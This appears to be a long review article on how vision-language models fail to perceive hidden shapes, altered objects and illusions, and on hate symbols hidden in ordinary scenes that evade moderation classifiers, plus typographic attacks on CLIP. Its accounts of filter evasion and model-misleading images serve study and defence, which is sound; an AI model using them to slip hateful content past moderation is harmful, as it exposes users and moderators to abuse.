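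The explanation has changed. Hemmat and colleagues attributed the low scores to a bias towards scenes and textures. In their images, the hidden shape is larger than the elements that form it and coarser than their detail, so a model could miss it for either reason. Decoy Font removes the difference in size, and the models still fail. A conflict of spatial frequency can therefore cause this failure by itself, without any difficulty in assembling parts, though it may not explain every hidden shape that a model misses.

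### Stamps, watermarks and private messages

Companies use VLMs to transcribe contracts, invoices and archives. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that stamps and watermarks could cause the same problem. A faint "void" or "draft" behind the print can change what a document means. If a model transcribes only the print, the transcript will look complete and correct, and nobody will have a reason to check it.

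How often this happens in real documents is unknown, because DecoyBench contains none. Its text is all in English, in one style of one font. A watermark is usually much larger than the print and does not line up with it letter by letter, which should make the two easier to separate. Many stamps have sharp edges. Anyone who depends on such markings should test a model on real scans, including some without markings, since asking about a watermark may prompt some models to invent one.

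Decoy Font is weak protection for private text. All six models could read the shading in a small copy of the image, so the font hides the message only from a system that processes the image once, at full size. Shrinking does not work this well on every image, and it restored much less of the text in Peng and colleagues' pictures. Lu has also suggested using the font in CAPTCHAs, but a bot could try several sizes too.

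The font doesn't hide text from web crawlers either, although *A new font promises to hide your text from AI* (Folta) describes it that way. A crawler reads the characters in a page's code, not their appearance on the screen. The font protects text only when it is saved as an image, which screen readers can't read. A written description would make the message accessible to people who use screen readers, but crawlers could read it too. Mixfont's web tool lets users choose both texts. The downloadable font file instead fills the outlines with gibberish, which some chatbots treat as suspicious and offer to analyse.

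Lu made similar claims for Ghost Font, an earlier experiment that forms words from moving dots, but users soon found prompts that let chatbots read it. Lu told Fast Company Middle East, in *This anti-AI font was made with AI*, that slowing AI down is already helpful. Slowing AI down is a reasonable defence against casual copying, but it does not protect a message that must stay secret. Lu thinks models may read Decoy Font easily within months.

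Hemmat and colleagues warned in 2024 that people could use the same gap to get hateful material past content filters, by hiding it in the shapes of a scene.

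## Illusions and altered objects, where expectation overrides the image

In 2025, five leading VLMs answered "four" for nearly every picture of a five-legged animal, such as a dog, when asked how many legs it had. A model with a simple preference for local detail should have noticed the extra leg, which is visible in one small region of an otherwise ordinary animal. The familiar whole hid the local change, the reverse of what happens when a model reads the small S's and misses the large H they form. The first evidence of this kind came from optical illusions.

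### Why a correct answer may be recall

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two identical circles look different in size because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A VLM could correctly say that the two are equal without comparing them. The illusion is shown and explained all over the internet, so the model could recognise the picture and repeat the explanation.

Enlarging one of the circles in a copy of the image helps separate the two possibilities, because the model should change its answer if it compares the circles but not if it recalls the explanation.

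*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to illusions, charts, maps, posters and other pictures. It has 165 original images, 181 copies edited by hand, and 1,129 yes-or-no questions. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, correctly answered 79.56% of questions about the originals but only 38.37% of those about the edited images. It got every version of a question right just 31.42% of the time.

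The researchers also sorted the failures with a decision tree. It attributes a failure to memory if the model is right about the original image but gives the same answer for the edited copy, where that answer is wrong. If the model is wrong or unsure about the original, the tree attributes the failure to misperception. Some questions need no picture, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. For those, the tree uses the model's answer without an image in place of its answer about the original, and attributes the failure to memory if that answer is definite but wrong. The tree attributed 21.86% of GPT-4V's failures to memory and 46.17% to misperception, and classed the rest as mixed or uncertain. So even in 2023, memory was not the main explanation for failures across the benchmark.

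The tree can also point to the wrong cause. A model will also repeat its answer if it cannot detect the edit, or if it answers "yes" to nearly everything, as LLaVA-1.5 tended to.

These scores are now out of date. LLM Stats' *Hallusion Bench* ranks Qwen3.5-27B first of sixteen models, with 70.0%. That figure may be overall accuracy, on which GPT-4V had already scored 67.58%, so it can't be reliably compared with GPT-4V's 31.42%.

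Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues (2024) tried to keep memorised illusions out of their benchmark, *IllusionVQA*. They collected more than 3,500 images from the web, asked GPT-4V to describe them, and discarded every illusion it described accurately. This left 374 images and made the benchmark harder for GPT-4V than a fair sample of illusions would have been.

One task has 435 multiple-choice questions about what an image shows. GPT-4V scored 62.99% after seeing four solved examples, and a majority vote of three people scored 91.03%. In the other task, the viewer sees two drawings of solid objects side by side and must say which, if either, is geometrically impossible. GPT-4V scored 49.7%, compared with 25% for guessing, and people made no mistakes. Each corner of an impossible object usually looks fine by itself, and the contradiction appears only when the viewer relates the corners to one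 another, so this task comes close to a test of global form.

GPT-4V beat people in two categories of the first task. It scored 69.57% on illusions of size, where people scored 63.04%, and 82.61% on illusions of colour, where people scored 60.87%. Human vision is most easily fooled in these categories, and knowing the usual explanation helps most there. By 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini had raised the model score on *IllusionVQA* to 71.49%, still well below the human score.

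Models can describe a picture in detail without seeing it. The Decoder reports on a test in which researchers asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models tested confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. The mazes in TopoPerception avoid this problem because models have nothing to recall about them.

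### The same circles without the illusion

When a model answers an edited illusion incorrectly, the error alone does not show whether it ignored the change or failed to see it. To test this, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, altered 27 classic illusions so that the correct answer reversed, then made control versions of both the original and altered images by removing whatever causes the illusion. For the Ebbinghaus figure, this leaves two circles with nothing around them. They also asked every question in two opposite forms ("same?" and "different?") and gave credit only if the model got both right.

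Their main measure is a ratio:

R = (drop in accuracy from original to altered, with the illusion) / (the same drop, without it).

| Model | Illusion, original (%) | Illusion, altered (%) | No illusion, original (%) | No illusion, altered (%) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52 | 20.90 | 92.07 | 50.17 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
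| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.69 | 23.14 | 88.97 | 30.34 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 |

GPT-5 is the clearest case of recall. It got about half of the altered pictures right when they contained no famous illusion, but almost none when they did. Qwen3-VL-235B did badly on altered pictures even without a famous illusion to remember, so most of its failures must have another cause, such as missing small differences or answering "the same" by default. Sun and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains all the models' results, and the table supports this.

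A ratio well below 1 is meant to indicate weak vision, but two models with low ratios performed very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well on original and altered illusions, whereas the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B did badly on both. Removing the surrounding circles also makes a picture less cluttered, which could help a model for reasons unrelated to memory. GPT-5's accuracy on the control pictures, which contain no illusion, fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations became stronger. Stronger alterations should be easier to see, so the controls may be difficult for some other reason.

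Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully greatly changed their scores on illusions of size. GPT-5's score on the altered versions rose by 63.97 percentage points, but its score on the originals fell by 84.30. GPT-5 seems mostly to have exchanged one default answer for the opposite one, since it should have kept getting the originals right if it had begun to compare the circles. Sun and colleagues instead describe the change as a switch from recall to visual analysis.

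### Extra legs, stripes and rows

Illusions are a special case because people misjudge them too. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of things that people find easy to judge. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, making three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and to change the logos on cars and shoes. They used ordinary software to add or remove stars and stripes on flags, add or remove rows and columns on game boards, and remove or replace single pieces on chessboards. They also included six classic illusions and a set of grids with one odd cell.

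The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered pictures, so they could name the subjects and give the usual numbers.

On the main test, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy and gave the expected answer 75.70% of the time. They counted the legs of the altered animals correctly 2.12% of the time and the rows and columns of the altered boards 2.26% of the time, and they scored 0.44% on car logos. The 17.05% average is slightly inflated because it includes the unaltered illusions, on which the models scored 78.02%. Leaving those out, and keeping the altered illusions, on which they scored 23.74%, lowers the overall average to about 13%.

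Of the wrong answers about animals, 94.14% were the normal number for the animal. VLMs are often poor at counting, but a model that simply miscounted five legs would sometimes say three or six, so these errors suggest expectation. Asking directly whether a five-legged animal had four legs, or the equivalent for another subject, did not help much, as the models were right only 25.11% of the time.

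Vo and colleagues then removed the background, which for an animal meant showing little more than the legs. Accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell to 35.12%. Writing the subject's name at the top of the picture lowered accuracy by 4.49 points. Both changes affect how strongly the picture suggests a familiar subject, and the answers shifted as they would if expectation were influencing them. Larger open models also gave the expected answer more often than smaller ones. Qwen2.5-VL gave it 67.94% of the time in its 72-billion-parameter version and 52.56% in its 7-billion-parameter version.

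People did better. With limited viewing time, they scored from about 45% to 96%, but they could count legs almost without error after two seconds.

GPT-5, which came out later in 2025, averaged 30.72%. Most of its improvement came from chess pieces, which it counted correctly 84.72% of the time. It scored 4.76% on animals.

### A pattern nobody could have memorised

The grids test a different kind of expectation. Each grid has 6 to 12 cells per side, and each cell contains dots or tally marks. The number of marks per cell rises steadily from one at the edge to as many as six in the middle. One cell breaks the pattern by having one mark too many, one too few, or another shape in place of a dot. The model has to count the marks in that cell.

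Vo and colleagues invented the pattern, so no model could have learned it from the internet. The five models were right 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of their answers were the number that the surrounding cells implied. The researchers conclude that a picture's overall pattern can override what a model sees in one part of it.

These figures support that conclusion less strongly than the leg counts do, though it may still be right. The number that fits the pattern always differs from the true number by exactly one. If a model miscounted by one in a random direction, half of its wrong answers would match the pattern by chance. In the experiment, 56.02% did. Real miscounts are sometimes off by more than one, which would lower the share expected by chance, so the neighbouring cells probably have some influence. Filling those cells with random numbers of marks and asking about the same odd cell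 would show how strong that influence is.

### Is the encoder or the language model at fault?

Information about an animal's fifth leg is lost somewhere between the picture and the model's answer. Vo and colleagues used linear probes to look for it in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that joins a SigLIP vision encoder to a language model with half a billion parameters. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and trained the probes on 5,598 of them. They did the same with plain pictures of four or five rectangles.

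| Where the answer comes from | Animals (%) | Rectangles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26 | 99.42 |
| Probe after the projection | 91.24 | 98.41 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 100.00 |
| The full model's own answer | 49.71 | 65.52 |

The full model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. A model that always gave that answer would have an accuracy of 49.71%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides this evidence with what it has memorised.

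*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from an overlapping group, reached a similar conclusion with pictures that require almost no prior knowledge. It gave VLMs seven simple tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap, counting the crossings of two lines, and naming the letter inside a red oval. Four leading models of the time averaged 58.07%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. Small models still score low on the test. In April 2026 the highest score listed on Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind* was 61.9, for Qwen3-VL-8B.

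Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on the encoders of two small open models to do the circle and crossing-line tasks. The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time. The full models scored 73.21% and 83.63% on the circles, and 33.14% and 37.78% on the lines, where guessing among the three possible answers gives 33.33%.

"Vision language models are blind" suggests that VLMs fail because the encoder processes the image before the question arrives, and so cannot concentrate on the gap between the circles. This explanation fits awkwardly with the paper's own probing result. If a probe can read the answer from the encoder's output almost perfectly, the encoder did not need the question.

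Other comparisons point to the language model. Two versions of LLaVA-OneVision use the same type of encoder, but the one with a 72-billion-parameter language model averaged 45.92% on the seven tasks, compared with 18.82% for the one with half a billion. Vo and colleagues tested Molmo, an open model that can mark the position of each object before giving a count. Molmo-72B counted the legs of altered animals correctly 48.90% of the time overall and 90.11% when it marked the legs first. Molmo chose when to mark them, so the pictures where it did may have been easier, but information about the legs had clearly reached its language model.

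### What a narrow probe leaves out

The leg probe only has to distinguish four legs from five, and it learns to do so from thousands of labelled pictures much like those in the test. A VLM's language model has to answer any question about any picture, and it may not have learned which combination of numbers in the image vectors corresponds to an extra leg. Information that a probe extracts easily can therefore still be of little use to the VLM.

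Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found an example of how narrow a probe can be. A probe trained on circles that nearly touched or barely overlapped also worked on circles that were farther apart or overlapped more. A second probe, trained on those easier cases, did poorly on the close ones, even though both had access to the same kind of vectors. The second probe had learned to separate distant circles from heavily overlapping ones, which is not quite the same as detecting whether circles overlap.

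The leg probe's accuracy may also be partly due to how the pictures were made. An image generator drew each five-legged animal by first drawing the animal and then editing the picture to add a leg. If the four-legged pictures did not go through a similar edit, a probe could tell the two groups apart by traces of editing anywhere in the picture. Cropping the pictures to the legs, which left the probe's accuracy at 95.98%, would not remove such traces. A better control would run the four-legged animals through the same editor and change something other than the number of legs. Testing the probe on three-legged birds, or on leg counts absent from its training data, would also help.

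The probe's success at the language model's last layer is suggestive, but this evidence also has a gap. The probe used an average over many positions in the sequence, whereas a language model produces its answer from the last position. The leg count could be present in the average without reaching that position.

Expectation cannot fully explain this small model's errors, because it had no reason to expect four rectangles and still got only 65.52% right. When Vo and colleagues weakened the expectation by cropping the animal pictures to the legs, the model gave the expected answer less often, 78.30% of the time, but its accuracy also fell, to 41.95%. Part of the problem is evidently that a very small language model is bad at counting, and larger models may not fail in the same proportions.

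Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, offer a more careful way to find the cause of an error, though they test factual questions about photographs, not altered objects. If a model gives the wrong country for a famous palace, for example, they first check whether it recognises the palace by asking whether the picture shows that palace and then whether it shows each of three others. If the model passes, they repeat the factual question with the palace's name in it. A correct answer then means that the model had learned the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. In four open models, some failures came before recognition and others after it. They present these categories as practical labels and do not claim that every error has a single cause.

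Whether the failure comes from the encoder or the language model seems to depend on what the picture contains. An encoder trained on captions apparently keeps enough information to tell four legs from five or to detect a gap between two circles, so the failure comes later. But when Peng and colleagues and Hemmat and colleagues probed the encoder's output for coarse hidden letters and shapes, the probes often failed to identify them. The encoder is a more likely source of the failure for those images, although a failed probe cannot prove it.

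### What the local-bias account must concede

In the experiments on altered objects, VLMs overlooked legs, stripes and entire rows of a board, all of which a viewer could find by inspecting one part of the picture. These errors don't fit a simple local bias, which would lead models to report details accurately but miss the wholes they form.

These results do not show a global bias either. A model can identify a puma from its face or fur alone, then answer that it has four legs from general knowledge about pumas. The "whole" that overrides the image is a familiar category rather than a global form such as the large H. The same model can therefore miss a fifth leg because it recognises the animal, and miss an animal drawn in typed symbols because it cannot assemble the shape.

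More of the evidence fits the view that VLMs tend to answer from whatever they recognise most readily. In an image of an insult spelled out in small compliments, they most readily recognise the small words. In Decoy Font they recognise the crisp outlines, and in a picture of a five-legged dog they recognise the dog. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found the same tendency with rows of overlapping circles that resembled the Olympic logo. When there were more than five circles and Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted them, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time.

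This account's weakness is that almost any result can be made to fit it afterwards. To test it, researchers would need to measure how easily a model recognises each kind of content alone, then predict which one it will report when the two conflict. The account also does not explain why models struggle with two unfamiliar lines or with adjacent letters. Models did better on most of these tasks when Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues put more space between the shapes or letters, which suggests a separate problem with fine spatial detail.

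When a VLM inspects equipment or products, errors caused by expectation are hard to notice because they look like normal reports. A model that overlooks a missing bolt will describe a complete machine. Repeating the question is unlikely to expose the error. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on each question, the most common answer accounted for 92.79% of the replies, and the models rated their confidence at 91.25% on average but were right 17.89% of the time. All five models had perfect scores on unaltered pictures, so a trial has to include machines with known faults to reveal the problem.

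## Hateful images hidden in ordinary scenes

In autumn 2023, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were hiding hate symbols in AI-generated pictures of ordinary scenes. *For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, describes pictures containing Nazi emblems, images of Hitler, racist slogans, and an antisemitic caricature called the Happy Merchant. Viewers often miss the hidden content at first, and the people who post it treat recognizing it as an inside joke. According to the Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Generative Hate*, images with hidden words became common at about the same time.

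The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that tracks extremism, found similar pictures on Telegram, Gab, X and TikTok. Examples in its *Propaganda for Fun* include a winter cabin that hides a skull emblem popular with white supremacists, and a family portrait that hides a call for a nuclear attack on Israel. In April 2024 a white supremacist group rented three billboards near Detroit. One showed a mountain range that appears to contain an image of Hitler. The billboard company apologised and said the messages were "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters". It is unclear whether those filters were software, people or both.

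None of these accounts estimates how many such pictures circulated or how many got past automated filters. They do explain that these filters matter because the pictures take little time or skill to make, so a few users can produce more variations than human moderators can review.

### The same messages, open and hidden

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, measured how well automated systems detect such images. They started with 62 hateful messages, 23 of them slurs or slogans and 39 pictures of symbols. An image generator blended each message into 30 scenes, which gave 1,860 pictures. The generator's safety filter, which the researchers had switched off, would have blocked only 3.0% of them.

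Three members of the research team then looked at every picture. They rated visibility as high if most of them could see the message immediately, and low if most could see it only in a blurred or shrunken copy. They set aside 289 pictures in which the message was incomplete or unrecognisable. This left 1,571 pictures, 1,031 with high visibility and 540 with low. Hidden text was harder to see than hidden symbols. Visibility was low for 59% of the text pictures, compared with 19% of the symbol pictures.

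These annotators knew which messages to look for, so "high visibility" does not mean that a person scrolling past would notice. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested people who had not been warned. They made posts in which a printed sentence is missing one word and elements of the scene form that word, completing a harmful message. Among 114 people, phone users judged 71% of these posts harmful and computer users 64%. Four other people, who knew there were hidden words, read 95.75% of them. Each of the 114 saw only two posts of this type and no harmless ones for comparison, so some may have objected to the sentence alone. Still, many ordinary viewers probably understand the message.

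Qu and colleagues tested six moderation classifiers, which label images as safe or unsafe, and nine VLMs. The table shows all the classifiers and five of the VLMs. Each score is the percentage of hateful pictures that the system flagged. The last column gives false alarms, which are harmless pictures with hidden digits that the system flagged as hateful.

| System | Open text (%) | Hidden text (%) | Open symbols (%) | Hidden symbols (%) | Hidden digits, false alarms (%) |
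|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6 | 20.9 | 84.6 | 24.5 | 17 |
| Image generator's safety filter | 65.2 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Microsoft, multimodal | 21.7 | 0.2 | 43.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Microsoft, images only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 3.2 | 3 |
| GPT-4V | 82.6 | 1.3 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 10 |
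| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 3.0 | 89.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Qwen-VL | 73.9 | 1.0 | 82.1 | 1.7 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Next | 8.7 | 0.5 | 43.6 | 0.7 | 9 |

GPT-4o flagged every message shown openly, but only 2.3% of the hidden text and 3.2% of the hidden symbols. It did little better when the message was obvious to the annotators, flagging 4.0% of the high-visibility symbols. Q16, an open-source classifier, caught hidden messages most often, but its score still fell from 69.6% for openly shown text to 20.9% for hidden text, and from 84.6% to 24.5% for symbols.

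The VLM scores are averages over three prompts. The most explicit one warned the model that the picture was an optical illusion and told it to look for disguised letters or symbols. The researchers also tried a longer prompt that told the models to blur and shrink the picture, raise its contrast and then look for a pattern. GPT-4o could not edit the picture in these ways, and its detection rate fell to 0.4% for both text and symbols. LLaVA-Next reached 10.2% for text and 9.0% for symbols with this prompt, the best scores of any VLM.

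The false alarms make some of these results look even worse. Q16 flagged 17% of the pictures with hidden digits, so it was only about 1.4 times as likely to flag a hidden hate symbol as a hidden digit. GPT-4o was about equally likely to flag either. LLaVA-Next's best scores are close to its false-alarm rate of 9%, although Qu and colleagues do not say which prompt they used for the digits. They conclude that the systems are generally reliable on harmless pictures, which is fair for most of them but not for Q16 or GPT-4V. Gemini 2 flagged no digits, so it probably detected something in the 60 or so hateful pictures it flagged, all of which were high-visibility.

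### Seeing a symbol and judging it hateful

A system can miss a hateful picture for reasons unrelated to perception. Of the 23 texts and 39 symbols shown openly, OpenAI's Omni flagged one text and one symbol, while Google's SafeSearch flagged no texts and six symbols. Omni has no explicit category for hateful images, so Qu and colleagues used its overall classification of pictures as safe or unsafe. If a classifier doesn't flag a swastika that fills the whole image, its failure to flag a hidden one isn't evidence that it can't see it. Better perception alone would not fix such a product, because it would also have to learn to treat the symbol as hateful.

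GPT-4o scored perfectly on open messages, but a score near 100% was guaranteed because Qu and colleagues had used GPT-4o to choose the messages. They began with 70 candidates and dropped the eight that it did not consider hateful. This selection makes GPT-4o's misses on the hidden messages easier to interpret, because it had already recognised every one of them as hateful when nothing hid them.

Lenient judgement cannot explain most of GPT-4o's misses, because the model failed to identify more than 90% of the hidden messages. The researchers also asked the models what they saw and whether the picture contained a hidden message. GPT-4o identified the message in 5.6% of the text pictures and 6.5% of the symbol pictures, about twice as often as it had flagged them, so it may sometimes have noticed a message but decided that the picture was harmless art. The comparison is rough, because one of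 the new prompts told the model that there might be a hidden hateful message, and an answer about a symbol counted as correct if it merely called the content offensive.

A model trained to avoid offensive language might also see a slur and refuse to repeat it. The digits are a good control for this, since no model has a reason to withhold a 7. Qu and colleagues showed the models 260 pictures with hidden digits. Gemini 2 named 9.5% of them correctly, GPT-4o 7.4%, and the others less. Someone who named a digit at random every time would have been right about 10% of the time. (The models often replied that nothing was hidden.)

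Li and colleagues separated reading from judging more directly and included some newer models. They first showed each message as black text on a white background. GPT-4o read all of the words but flagged only 73.2% of the messages as harmful, and Gemini 2.5 Pro read 98.7% and flagged 68.0%. So nearly all of the models' misses on plain text were errors of judgement. When the elements of a scene formed the words, both models read only 0.3% of them, and none of the twelve models in the study read more than 2.1%.

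Flagging a post also does not prove that a model saw the hidden word. Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 30.8% of the posts in which the scene formed a word but read only 0.5% of those words, so it was presumably reacting to something else, perhaps the incomplete sentence. Without harmless posts for comparison, the 30.8% cannot count as successful detection.

In another version of the posts, separate objects such as seashells spelled out the word. GPT-4o read 90.6% of these words and flagged 68.5% of the posts, nearly as many as with plain text. A pleasant scene therefore hardly affected how often GPT-4o flagged a harmful message it could read. These words exist only in the arrangement of the objects, and GPT-4o could read them, just as it could read Wang and colleagues' large insults made of symbols. Its failure with words formed by the scene itself is therefore not due to a general inability to assemble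 parts into letters.

The shells probably stand out from the sand, whereas letters formed by a scene share their edges with hair, clothing and other objects the model recognises. Li and colleagues also tested words made only of a soft change in brightness across a photograph, and GPT-4o read 6.8% of them. This fits the Decoy Font results, where models missed soft letters behind sharp ones. The three kinds of picture differ in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

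### Does the encoder keep only the scene?

Qu and colleagues blame the vision encoder. Q16, the LLaVA models, the CogVLM models and the generator's safety filter all use CLIP encoders, so the researchers examined CLIP's vectors for the hateful pictures. In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, pictures of the same scene clustered together regardless of their message. The image vectors were also more similar to the vectors of the scene descriptions than to those of the hateful messages.

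The researchers then mapped which patches of a picture CLIP relied on to match it with a given word or phrase. For a picture of a collapsed building, "truck" and "red bricks" highlighted the right areas, but "female symbol" did not highlight the symbol that the rubble formed. Qu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data contained few such pictures, that captions describe the most conspicuous things in an image, and that CLIP's attention is fixed once it has processed a picture, whereas people can look again differently.

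The clusters show that the scene influences the vectors most, as expected, since it determines nearly all the colours and objects. The vectors may still encode the message, because a two-dimensional map of vectors with hundreds of numbers each can easily hide a small but consistent difference.

A better test in the same paper used a linear probe on CLIP's unmodified vectors to distinguish hateful pictures from harmless illusions, which contained digits, objects or ordinary words. The probe was right 62.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With roughly 600 test pictures, that is clearly better than chance, but it is too weak for a useful filter. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) did better with the same hateful pictures. They left CLIP unchanged, trained small networks on its vectors for the original pictures, and reached 79.5% balanced accuracy, the average of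 the scores on hateful and harmless pictures.

So the hidden message does leave a trace in the vectors, but it is hard to say how detailed that trace is. Chen and Soydaner's networks are more powerful than a linear probe, and the only messages hidden in their harmless pictures were digits, so a network could learn what a hidden digit looks like and call everything else hateful, without being able to tell one hate symbol from another. They split the data by message, which limits how much a network can gain by memorising particular messages. But different pictures of the same kind of symbol could still appear in both the training and test sets, and they report that performance falls on unfamiliar families of symbols.

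The attention maps are weaker evidence, because a large hidden symbol can cover much of the picture, making it unclear which patches the model ought to highlight. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used hidden characters in known positions and examined the fifth of the image that received the most attention from CLIP. Nearly all of that attention fell on the characters when they were plain, and 59.6% did when they were hidden. Removing fine detail while keeping the coarse pattern raised the share to 73.7%. This is good evidence that fine detail draws CLIP's attention away from the characters. But more than half of the strongest attention was on them even before the detail was removed, so attention to the right place was evidently not enough for CLIP to recognise them.

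These findings do not directly explain the closed models' failures, because outsiders do not know what encoders GPT-4o, Gemini or the commercial classifiers use, and similar failures can have different causes. GPT-4o flagged most of the hateful pictures after Qu and colleagues blurred them and adjusted their contrast, which made the messages easier to see. This is some indirect evidence that GPT-4o's problem is also one of perception, but it does not show whether the message had been lost in the encoder or later. Tu and colleagues report the same shift of attention in Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they must have inferred it from the model's answers because the model is closed.

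The evidence that the encoder is at fault is stronger for open models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B read 0.6% of Li and colleagues' scene-formed words and the 7B version read 0.5%, although the larger model has a far more capable language model and the same encoder design. After Li and colleagues retrained only the encoder, the 7B version could read most of the words with its language model unchanged. Peng and colleagues' probes of another Qwen model also pointed to the encoder, whereas the probes for five-legged animals pointed to the language model.

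### Newer models and real moderation

The VLMs that Qu and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. In March 2026, Tu and colleagues tested newer models on realistic scenes with hidden digits, English letters or Chinese characters. GPT-5.2 read 3.3% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 3.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro read 5.2%. All three read at least 87% of the same characters on a white background. Ten people read 99.0% of the hidden ones. The researchers noticed that the background detail also drew people's attention at first, but that they then squinted or moved back.

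When the background was a texture, such as stripes or random noise, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 74.4% of the small hidden characters but 1.7% of the large ones. People read nearly all of both. The size groups are not perfectly matched, because the large characters were often complicated Chinese ones and the small ones were strings of characters. That cannot explain much of the gap, since Gemini read 91.4% of the large characters on a white background. Its trouble with large characters on textures is what one would expect if it worked mainly from fine detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not show this pattern, because it read almost nothing at any size.

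Detection also depends on how strongly the hidden pattern shows through the scene. For *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 6,000 harmless pictures with shapes or words hidden at three strengths. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 1.1% of the faintest shapes and 12.3% of the strongest. For words, the rates were 0.1% and 6.9%. A single detection rate can therefore mislead, because researchers can raise or lower it by choosing clearer or fainter pictures. It helps to separate high-visibility images from low-visibility ones, as Qu and colleagues did, and to compare models with people on the same images.

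These results agree with the models' low scores on the hidden words in Pu and colleagues' *GestaltBench* and on Peng and colleagues' pictures from a working moderation system. Of these tests, Peng and colleagues' is the closest to real use. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (2026) describes an image size above which VLMs no longer reliably detect harmful words drawn with harmless typed characters. Similarly, GPT-4o read more of Wang and colleagues' insults when they were smaller.

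All of these tests measure reading, and most use harmless content, but Tu and colleagues included harmful hidden patterns modelled on Qu and colleagues' dataset. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, detected 4.3% of them. It recognised 22.0% of hidden digits and 34.0% of hidden animals. The harmful patterns may have been harder to see, or the model may have avoided naming them. Chen and Soydaner reused the original hateful pictures in July 2026, but did not test any newer VLMs on them. Given the low reading scores, current models would probably still miss the hidden content in most of these pictures. A direct test would check this and show how the models judge the messages they can read.

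Moderation systems also miss harmful content for the opposite reason, because it is too small. *Yuvion VL* (2026) introduces a VLM trained for content moderation and gives examples of harmful content that general-purpose models overlooked, including a tiny emblem of the cult Aum Shinrikyo on a phone's home screen and a small nude painting on the cover of an engineering textbook. These examples illustrate the new model's strengths, so they do not show how often general-purpose models fail. Still, a simple preference for local detail does not explain these misses or the missed fifth legs.

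Platforms still remove some of the missed pictures because they also act on reports from users, as Cauberghs notes. The text around a picture can also point to the hidden image. ADL describes a post on X in which the Happy Merchant appears in a picture of people crossing water, under a caption asking who is behind migration to the United States. A moderator who reads that caption has a reason to look at the picture again. Of the detection rates above, only those for Li and colleagues' posts reflect such clues, because that test included the sentence with the picture.

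A filter more sensitive to hidden patterns would also flag some harmless pictures by mistake. People see faces in clouds and letters in branches, and Cauberghs asks how moderators or software could tell a deliberate symbol from an accidental resemblance. Qu and colleagues did not test this, because every harmless picture in their false-alarm test contained a deliberately hidden digit. A platform would need to know how often the filter flags photographs with nothing hidden in them. Such photographs vastly outnumber hateful illusions, so even a low rate of false alarms could give human moderators more pictures than they can check.

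## Written words that override the picture

VLMs rarely detect a slur formed by the shapes of a scene, but a word written plainly on a piece of paper can make them misidentify the object beside it. Researchers call this a typographic attack. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) first described it in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. When shown an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod", CLIP chose the label "iPod". The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that a dog was identified as a pizza when the word "pizza" appeared in the picture, and a poodle as a piggy bank when the picture contained several dollar signs.

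Goh and colleagues found units inside CLIP that respond to both literal and symbolic forms of a thing. The dollar signs, for instance, activated a unit for finance. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes the attack as a side effect of this abstraction, and one that earlier systems probably did not have. If a photograph of a thing and its written name activate the same units, CLIP can mistake one for the other.

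The choice of labels also contributed to these errors. CLIP can only pick the closest label from a list, and if the list contains "apple" and "iPod" but not "an apple with a note on it", neither label describes the whole picture. People soon found that wording the labels more carefully made such errors much rarer, so CLIP's vectors evidently contained information about more than the written word.

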